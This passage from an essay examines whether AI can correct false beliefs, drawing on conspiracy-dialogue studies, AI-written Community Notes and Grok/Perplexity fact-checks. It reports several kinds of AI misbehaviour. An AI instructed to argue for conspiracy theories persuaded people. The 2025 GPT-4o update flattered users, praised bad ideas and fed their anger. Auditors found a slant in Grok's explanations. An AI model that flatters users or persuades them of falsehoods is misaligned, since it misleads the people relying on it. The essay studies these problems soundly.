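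A messenger may also need to give her conclusion along with her evidence. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a community choosing between the correct theory of why things burn and a mistaken one, which holds that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. Half of the simulated researchers measured how much gas a fire absorbs, which fits both theories, and half measured changes in weight, which fit only the correct one. When the groups exchanged only what each theory predicted, those who measured gas went on favouring phlogiston. They switched to the correct theory when the groups also shared which theory they favoured. Real people are more complicated than simulated ones, but the result suggests that "I used to think the vaccine was risky, and I've changed my mind" might persuade people when a list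 of side effects would not.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can correct beliefs comes from research on conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's checked claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

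*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that problems with the public dataset made some figures hard to reproduce. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers in September 2026, and the reduction is still about 20 percent.

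To test why these conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and most started at around 80.

| What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
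| Informed people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Kept its answers short | 13.8 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Discussed an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

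Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The groups were too small to reveal modest differences, so a debate or a warning could still matter somewhat. Trust in AI helped a little, but belief fell substantially even among people with low trust in it. In another experiment, with nearly 1,000 participants, the conversations worked equally well when people thought they were talking to a human, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

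Corrections seem to work better when they address a person's own reasons for a belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested newer theories, about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else, while a fixed list of information lowered it by only about 1 point. Since a single tailored message kept most of the effect in the other experiments, the AI's main advantage seems to be that it answers the particular reasons somebody gives. A nurse does this too, but she can't know the evidence on every theory a member of the congregation might bring up.

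Costello and colleagues also asked participants how many of their friends and family agreed with the theory. Among the quarter whose circle agreed most, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat, against about 13 points for participants as a whole. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with a much weaker effect on beliefs that a person's whole circle shares, which are the beliefs a local leader would be defending. Participants also only had to move a slider on a screen, and did not have to tell their families that they had changed their minds.

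In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise this kind of research for treating persuasion as a short-term change in survey answers. They re-examined the transcripts of the 2024 study and found that some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Resistance was especially important among those most invested in their theory.

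The criticism is fair, though two months is longer than most such studies last. The limited effect is another reason for caution. After the standard conversation in the second experiment, average belief was still 66 out of 100, and only 23 percent of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it.

A larger worry is that the method can work even when the AI is wrong. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. The arguments for the theory also persuaded people. The AI was following instructions to mislead, but one that was simply mistaken could argue just as fluently. In 1986, an AI trained on the clay-soil studies might have talked many Cumbrian farmers out of their well-founded doubts.

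No trial seems to have compared a local opinion leader with an AI advisor at correcting the same false belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. If they are right, a nurse who looks up the evidence on her phone could combine evidence from the AI with her standing in the church. It would be worth testing this combination against the AI alone, particularly on beliefs the whole congregation shares.

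### Checking claims in public

A mother who changes her mind in a private chat may never tell anyone. Even corrections that people do share can spread less widely than the false claim. Zollman's review describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have heard the claim take an interest in the correction. Public corrections partly avoid this problem by appearing where people see the claim.

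Community Notes lets users of X attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Allen and colleagues (2024) judged about 97 percent of a sample of human-written notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But agreement takes time, and a note often appears after most of the people who will see the post have already seen it.

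AI could speed this up. In 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, while leaving the rating to people. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2025) had an AI combine the existing notes on a post into a new one. When participants had to choose, they preferred it to the best existing note about three quarters of the time. This measures what people find helpful, which is not quite the same as accuracy. But requiring approval from people with opposing views is a sensible safeguard, because both sides would have to overlook or accept any slant from the AI.

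Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied about 1.7 million requests on X for the AI assistants Grok or Perplexity to check a claim, in *@Grok Is This True?*. When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 53 percent of the time, and 14 percent of the time one rated it true and the other false. On 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok matched the professionals' ratings 55 percent of the time and Perplexity 58 percent. The professionals agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time, so the gap between them and the AIs is smaller than it first appears.

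The answers also changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when participants knew that an answer came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. This is understandable, given the slant auditors have found in Grok's explanations. An AI that one side distrusts has some of the same trouble the World Health Organization had in Kano.

Public fact-checking does little to settle local questions that online sources barely cover, such as whether the town's clinic keeps its vaccines cold enough. Few of the people who rate fact-checking notes on X will know, but the clinic's nurse can check the refrigerator.

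### Repairing one model or many people

OpenAI, like xAI after the Grok incidents, has had to repair a model for all its users at once. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. Users complained loudly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

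OpenAI could have avoided the problem. The company says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard test results were good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released the update. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. As in Cumbria, people with relevant experience noticed the problem and said so, but those in charge gave more weight to formal evidence that didn't measure the right thing.

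Gushing praise is also easy for anyone to spot in a single conversation, but a wrong figure for the risk of a rash looks the same as a right one. Users can discover the mistake only when they see what happens to their children weeks later, and most will have no reason to report it to the company. A developer could therefore fix a flattering tone in three days but take three years to learn of a mistake about peat. If local leaders stopped comparing the AI's answers with what they see around them, the developer would lose some of the people most likely to report such mistakes.

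Fixing the model also does not correct what people already believe, because many who heard the mistake will never ask again. A company that stores conversations could in principle find and write to those people. The nurse keeps no such records, but she has only forty families to tell and will see most of them on Sunday.
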